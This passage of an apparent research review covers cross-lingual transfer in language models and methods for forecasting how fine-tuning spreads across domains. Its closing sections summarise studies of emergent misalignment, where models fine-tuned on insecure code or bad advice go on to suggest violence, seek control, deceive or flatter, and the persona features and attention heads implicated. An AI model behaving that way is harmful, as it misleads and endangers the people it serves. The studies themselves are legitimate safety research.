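Transfer improved in both models, slightly more in Qwen, but measured alignment rose only in Llama. The alignment measure is an average over many layers and 20 languages, so it could hide an improvement in a few of them. Alternatively, the models may have benefited simply from more training on text in the five languages. A control trained on the same sentences without matching the translations would separate these explanations. In Llama, the ten test languages that received no alignment training gained only 0.4 points on average.

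Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that the benefit of alignment depended on the training that followed. They aligned copies of XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on four pairs of languages using seven combinations of training objectives. They then fine-tuned each copy on English and tested it in nine other languages. When they fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy was at most about four percentage points above or below that of the unaligned model.

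With the model frozen and only a linear readout trained, aligning whole sentences raised accuracy on sentence classification by 10 to 15 points, probably because a readout trained on English can work in another language if translations lie close to their English versions. The best of these models reached only about 87%, compared with 88% for the unaligned model after full fine-tuning, so alignment mostly provided an improvement that ordinary fine-tuning could produce anyway. Aligning individual words without the other objectives lowered accuracy by 6 to 20 points.

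Veitsman and colleagues also compared the gradients of the alignment objective with those of the later tasks. The gradients tended to point in similar directions for sentence classification, but were often nearly perpendicular or opposed for part-of-speech tagging. Under the one-step formula for transfer, nearly perpendicular gradients would produce little benefit and opposed gradients would do some harm, however close the representations of translated sentences are.

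A shared representation may also fail to produce transfer because the outputs remain separate. *mOthello* (2024) tests this with models that learn the moves of the board game Othello written in several artificial languages. Sharing some tokens across the languages helped align their representations but did not by itself produce transfer. Training the models to answer in one shared set of output tokens produced both alignment and transfer.

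### Vocabulary, translations and English

Cross-lingual transfer has several other possible explanations, some of which also explain how features come to be shared. One is shared vocabulary. Many pairs of languages have names, numbers and parts of words in common, so the model starts from some of the same tokens in both. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) tests this by training models on six language pairs and controlling which tokens each pair shared. Models with any shared tokens transferred better than models with none, and tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped most. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found transfer even without shared tokens.

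Another explanation is that the model has already learned much of the second language directly. Zero-shot transfer means only that fine-tuning included no examples in that language, and pretraining may have included billions of words of it. Some of this text appears alongside a translation. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing all bilingual documents from pretraining lowered a standard translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that switched between languages, which made up 72% of the bilingual text, raised it to 12.4.

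Part of this loss came from answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents answered in German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. The German it did produce was also worse.

Adding translations to the training text seems to have little effect on how much a model's representations are shared across languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares four models whose training text included 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% added translations. All four developed partly shared representations, and the proportion of translations made little or no difference to the amount of sharing. The effect on task performance is mixed. In *MuBench* (2025), replacing some ordinary English and Chinese text with translations improved overall performance,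 mainly in Chinese. In Huang and Lu's *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), pretraining on translations alone did not consistently improve language understanding, but pretraining on translations and then on ordinary text did.

A model might also convert everything into English internally. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured English representations, or had multilingual ones that lay closest to English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but English is the default output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds a shared space in the middle layers however much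 English dominated the training text, so a bias towards English does not create it.

If a model converted French and Chinese completely into English, all three languages would still share the same internals, but transfer should follow a different pattern. Errors in the two conversions would add up, so transfer between French and Chinese should generally be weaker than transfer between either of them and English.

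### Facts that stay in one language

Shared grammar does not guarantee shared knowledge. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 fictional facts to the pretraining text of bilingual models, such as what an invented company sells. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

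cross-lingual value = (accuracy gained per exposure in the other language) / (accuracy gained per exposure in the test language),

and averaged the two directions. A value of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language is as useful as reading it in the language of the test. A value of zero means that it doesn't help at all, and random error can push the estimate slightly below zero.

| Languages | Training method | Cross-lingual value |
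|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | Ordinary | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | Some words replaced by their translations | 2.2% |
| English and Arabic | Activations of translations pulled together | 2.5% |
| English and Arabic | Words mapped to the same tokens | 12.6% |
| Two copies of English | Separate tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies of English | 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7% |
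| Two copies of English | Identical embeddings at the start only | 78.6% |

These results are for models with 360 million parameters. Ordinary training of a model with seven billion parameters raised the value only to 5.9%. Yet bilingual training slightly improved the smaller model's general ability to predict text, compared with training on only one language's half of the data, so something useful other than the facts must have transferred between the languages.

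The two copies of English rule out differences in grammar or culture as the only cause. Both contained the same kind of text, split into tokens in the same way, but their token numbers differed, so the model had to learn a separate embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input) for each copy of a word. The two sets of embeddings had similar structures, and a linear map could largely align them, but the embeddings of matching words were not similar. This resembles the earlier example in which additions and subtractions had a perfect CKA score but no overlap. A model can represent two languages with the same geometry and still be unable to use in one what it learned in the other.

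Aligning activations across languages probably failed because it acted on averages over whole passages. An average can capture a passage's topic without linking an invented company's English name to its Arabic one, and a model that doesn't recognise the name cannot retrieve the fact. In the small models that Blum and colleagues trained, people, cities and years had the same tokens in both languages, which may be why facts transferred so much more easily.

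*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found the same problem with real facts. Researchers continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every Persian mention of the people or things they would ask about. They chose the wrong answer options to rule out guessing by association, and found very little sign that facts had transferred from English. A multilingual model answering a question in Persian may therefore be relying on what it read in Persian, even if its middle layers represent English and Persian very similarly.

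## Predicting where the effects of fine-tuning will spread

A developer who fine-tunes a language model on mathematics may want to know in advance which other abilities the training will change. Predicting this without training the model requires estimating which internals the fine-tuning will alter and which other domains depend on them. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that estimates both from the original model.

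### A forecast from sparse features

The method builds on in-context learning, in which a language model does better at a task after reading a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Earlier research had found similarities between the effects of such examples and those of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether putting solved examples in the prompt changes the same sparse autoencoder features as training on them. Their procedure has four steps.

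1. Run the original model on questions from the training set and record how active each feature is.
2. Run it on the same kind of questions again, with two worked answers from the training set placed before each one.
3. For each feature, square the difference between the two runs and average it over the questions. Keep the 100 features with the largest averages.
4. Run the original model on questions from another domain and measure how strongly it involves those 100 features.

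They call the result the SAE-based transferability score, and calculate the last step in two ways:

activity score = average over questions of the summed activations of the 100 features,

response score = average over questions of the sum, over the 100 features, of (activation with worked answers from that domain − activation without)².

Suppose fine-tuning changed only two features, one for equations and one for units of measurement. A typical engineering question activates them at 3 and 2, so engineering has an activity score of 5. A typical legal question activates them at 0.5 and 0, so law has a score of 0.5. The method therefore predicts a much larger change in engineering than in law.

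In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 predicted features were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The autoencoder has 28,672 features, so two random sets of 100 would usually share none. The overlap was 62 features after fine-tuning on code instead, and 57 after fine-tuning on conversations about mental health. The same procedure worked much less well on raw activations, because fine-tuning spread its changes more evenly over individual units than over sparse features.

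The features that moved seem to matter for mathematics. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell quickly when Zhang and colleagues zeroed these features, while zeroing random features did little harm. They also froze the model and trained only a small addition that acted through 3,000 predicted features in each of five layers. This raised mathematics accuracy from 74.7% to 76.9%, about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The same addition acting through random features lowered accuracy to 74.0%.

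The test of the forecast measured how accuracy changed in different subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows how each version of the score correlated with the size of the change in accuracy.

| Model | Activity score | Response score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Only the response score exceeded 0.7 in all three models. It also exceeded 0.7 when Qwen learned from code (0.77) or the mental health conversations (0.71).

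For Qwen, the researchers compared the score with simpler predictors. The similarity between the model's representations of the training and test domains had a correlation of only 0.11 with the change in accuracy. People usually offer this kind of similarity as evidence for premise 1, but here it was almost useless for forecasting. The similarity between the model's representations before and after fine-tuning had a higher correlation, 0.61, but it can be calculated only after training. The new score probably does better because it ignores most of what the two domains have in common and counts only the features that training is likely to change.

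### Limits of the forecast

The score predicts how much performance will change but not whether it will rise or fall, as one would expect if sharing only determines how strongly two domains interact. After training on LIMO, accuracy fell in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro, with drops of 9% to 12% in engineering. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is useful to know the size of a likely loss, which is true when most changes are losses. But the same fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on one mathematics test by 6.6 points and lowered it on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions by 2.9%, and a developer could not have used the score to predict which test would improve.

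The correlations are also likely to be too high, because the main test used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results. Leaving out the middle of a range usually strengthens a correlation. A single subject may also account for much of the correlation. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 9.3% in engineering and by no more than 3.7% in any other subject. The researchers repeated each test three times with similar results, but that doesn't address the choice of subjects. A test on all 14 subjects would be more convincing.

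They did show one practical use. While fine-tuning Qwen on LIMO, they added 220 examples from engineering and law, the subjects they had identified as changing most and least. More engineering examples substantially improved performance in engineering, but more law examples barely affected performance in law. Dividing the examples in proportion to the two scores balanced performance across both subjects, and the model kept 5.4 points of its 6.6-point gain in mathematics.

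The method did not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen this way on mathematics problems and again used worked answers to predict which features would move. The predicted features overlapped much less with those that moved, and the score correlated poorly with changes in accuracy. The correlation became strong again when they used the features that had moved. The second half of the method therefore seems to work for both kinds of training. For reinforcement learning, however, it can only spare developers from testing a model they have already trained.

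### How far representations drift

Another approach is to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's representations of material outside the training domain. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason, mostly about mathematics, and compared how well their gains transferred:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

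A negative index means that the model got worse at the other tasks while improving at mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce solutions from another source, often a stronger model. All nine publicly available models the researchers tested that were trained this way had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one.

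These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained their own versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, with or without its long reasoning. For reinforcement learning, they used only the final answers.

They measured drift by finding the two directions along which a layer's activations varied most on a given benchmark, then calculating the average position of the activations along those directions. They averaged these positions over the layers, and

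drift = distance between the average position before training and the average position after.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics score | Score on tasks needing little reasoning | Drift on mathematics | Drift on tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |
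| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers better because it preserves the model's representations. The table supports this less well than they suggest. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the representations drifted almost as much under reinforcement learning (36.9) as under supervised training with long reasoning (38.2), yet reinforcement learning raised the average score by 7.5 points and the supervised training lowered it by 24.6. Supervised training without long reasoning caused three times as much drift as supervised training with it, but lowered the score less.

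Drift does not determine transfer in the publicly available models either. S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and drifted by 7.5 on these tasks, but their indices were −36.8 and −6.7. OpenThinker2-32B, from the same original model, drifted by 726.8 and had an index of −24.5. The index divides by each model's gain in mathematics, so it partly reflects that gain. The drift measure is also crude because it covers only two directions, which easy or common features are likely to dominate, and captures how far the average moved but not whether the move was useful.

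Changes in the model's output are more informative about what went wrong. Huan and colleagues compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model. On a test of following instructions, the difference (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.283 for supervised training without long reasoning and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. When one prompt asked for a resignation email, the supervised model favoured many words typical of working through a problem, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the model trained by reinforcement learning changed only a few words, most of them relevant to the task.

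This resembles the erosion that Ren and colleagues described, in which a model gradually stopped answering in the required format. The model trained on long reasoning fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on a test of recognising false statements, which is much worse than guessing. It seems more likely that the model stopped answering in the expected form than that it lost nearly all its ability to tell true statements from false ones.

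The two kinds of training also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The rate was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference in drift, and perhaps in transfer. Training the supervised models at several learning rates and comparing versions with equal gains in mathematics would help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the kind of training.

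### Similar reasoning in the text

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are less optimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 publicly available models trained this way with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in domains the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points in others.

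They then trained three copies of a small reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. Training on mathematics made the model better at code, but training on either made it worse at knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on knowledge-intensive problems made it better at mathematics. No copy improved significantly on its two untrained domains combined.

The two studies may disagree because their models had different prior training. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to give usable answers to questions of any kind. The model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's solutions, so it probably had less of this general ability left to gain.

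Hu and colleagues explain transfer by how similar the reasoning is in the two domains, and they measured this in text rather than inside the models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculation or checking. They compared the mix of steps in two domains with the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero for identical mixes:

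divergence = sum over step types of (p − q) · ln(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of that step type in the two domains. If planning makes up 20% of the steps in one domain and 10% in the other, for example, it adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

| Pair of domains | Divergence | Transfer in the single-domain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 0.18 | Clearest from mathematics to code |
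| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.29 | From knowledge to mathematics only |
| Code and knowledge | 0.69 | None in either direction |

The order is what the explanation predicts, but three pairs could easily fall into the right order by chance. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge problems improved performance in mathematics while training on mathematics problems harmed performance on knowledge tasks. The researchers suggest that knowledge-intensive reasoning includes the steps of structured reasoning as well as others. That would explain the asymmetry, but the model trained on knowledge problems also got worse at the knowledge benchmarks, which is hard to explain by similarity of any kind. The researchers point out that the knowledge benchmarks differ more from one another than the mathematics benchmarks do (an average divergence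 of 0.19 compared with 0.15), but this gap seems too small to explain a loss.

Tasks with similar written reasoning could also share internals, since a circuit for checking a result might serve both algebra and code. Measuring the similarity of the text doesn't require access to a model's activations, so it is a useful baseline. A score based on internals would have to predict transfer better than this baseline before its predictions counted as evidence that the internals matter.

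### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in domains that have almost nothing in common with the training data. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

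Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

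Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the features for malicious characters, because they are more likely to give bad advice. Those features also affect answers on other subjects, so the model becomes malicious more generally. This closely fits the first three premises of the shared-internals argument: the features existed before fine-tuning, fine-tuning raised their activation, and changing their activation changed the model's behavior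 in other domains.

The steering results are evidence of causation as well as correlation. Subtracting the feature from fine-tuned models is better evidence that they depend on it than adding it to the original model, which shows only that the feature can cause misalignment. However, the researchers selected the ten features partly for their effects on the same questions, and suppressing a feature for malicious speech might reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. The feature is also only part of the explanation. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful recommendations, and different features became active in the two groups.

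The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The warning requires a fine-tuned model, so it comes later than a forecast from the original model, but before ordinary testing reveals a problem.

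The researchers also reversed the misalignment with little training. After 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Good advice in one domain therefore improved answers in others, as one would expect if both kinds of training act on the same features. The result could also mean that brief fine-tuning is easy to undo.

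### One direction or several

If bad advice on different subjects strengthens the same internals, models fine-tuned on different datasets should change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in 2025 by extracting a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model by intervening along a direction extracted from another, which showed that the directions had similar effects as well as similar geometry.

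Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended the test to attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They defined each copy's misalignment direction as the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then put the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far the model's state moved in that direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, three of the top five were the same in all three copies.

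Next they replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned models with those from the original model. This is close to the restoration experiment that premise 3 requires. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads from the same layers restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

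The comparison with random heads makes this stronger evidence than most freezing experiments provide. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

But the experiment used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers for the preference test all came from the medical model. Restoring a head's output also removes any changes that reached the head from earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning altered those heads themselves. Fine-tuning might also change the same three heads most even when the advice is good, so a comparison with a model trained on good advice would help.

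The main objection is that the training datasets were too similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on a wider range of material. Models trained on advice or general conversation had similar directions, but the similarity between their directions and those of models trained on code was low and sometimes negative. In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the insecure-code model's direction increased it. Bad medical advice and insecure code can therefore cause misalignment through different internal representations. The high similarities among advice models may partly reflect the style of their answers, since a direction calculated from whole answers can include style as well as intent.

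A single measure of misalignment can hide such differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models trained on 13 datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of the spread unresolved. Besides the persona account, some researchers point to the intentions implied by the training data and others to properties of the training process, and the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

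### Which questions the change reaches

Even within one fine-tuned model, some questions produce far more misaligned answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* whether the original model's representations could predict which questions would do so. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice. For each test question, they calculated how much of its original representation lay in the subspace that the training questions mainly occupied. They also measured how well the shifts in the training questions' representations could reproduce the shift in the test question's.

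Questions with more overlap before fine-tuning shifted more like the training questions. At layer 32, using the last token of each question, overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. At layer 64, the last layer, real overlap explained only 26%. Similarity within one network helped predict where fine-tuning would change representations here, though the evidence comes from three combinations of model, training data and test questions.

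Similar shifts can make answers harmful to different degrees. In a separate test, the researchers used the representations from before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the answers would be afterward, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. This is useful, but at least half of the variation came from the training data, chance and whatever else their measure missed.

The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learned the training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A forecast based only on the original model's internals would miss this effect, because it would be the same whether or not the developer stopped early. The paper found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and it was generally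 worse in larger ones. But Haseeb and Tahir saw high rates in a model with three billion parameters, so size is probably not a strict requirement.

Harm can also spread from training data that contains no bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviour that was right in one context, then tested them in another where the same behaviour was wrong. As a hypothetical example, a model might learn to discuss a patient's records with the patient's doctor and then do the same with the patient's employer. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51% on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31% on questions about privacy. A developer would not have found the problem by checking every training example for bad conduct, and a score that predicted only the size of the change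 would not have shown that it would be harmful.
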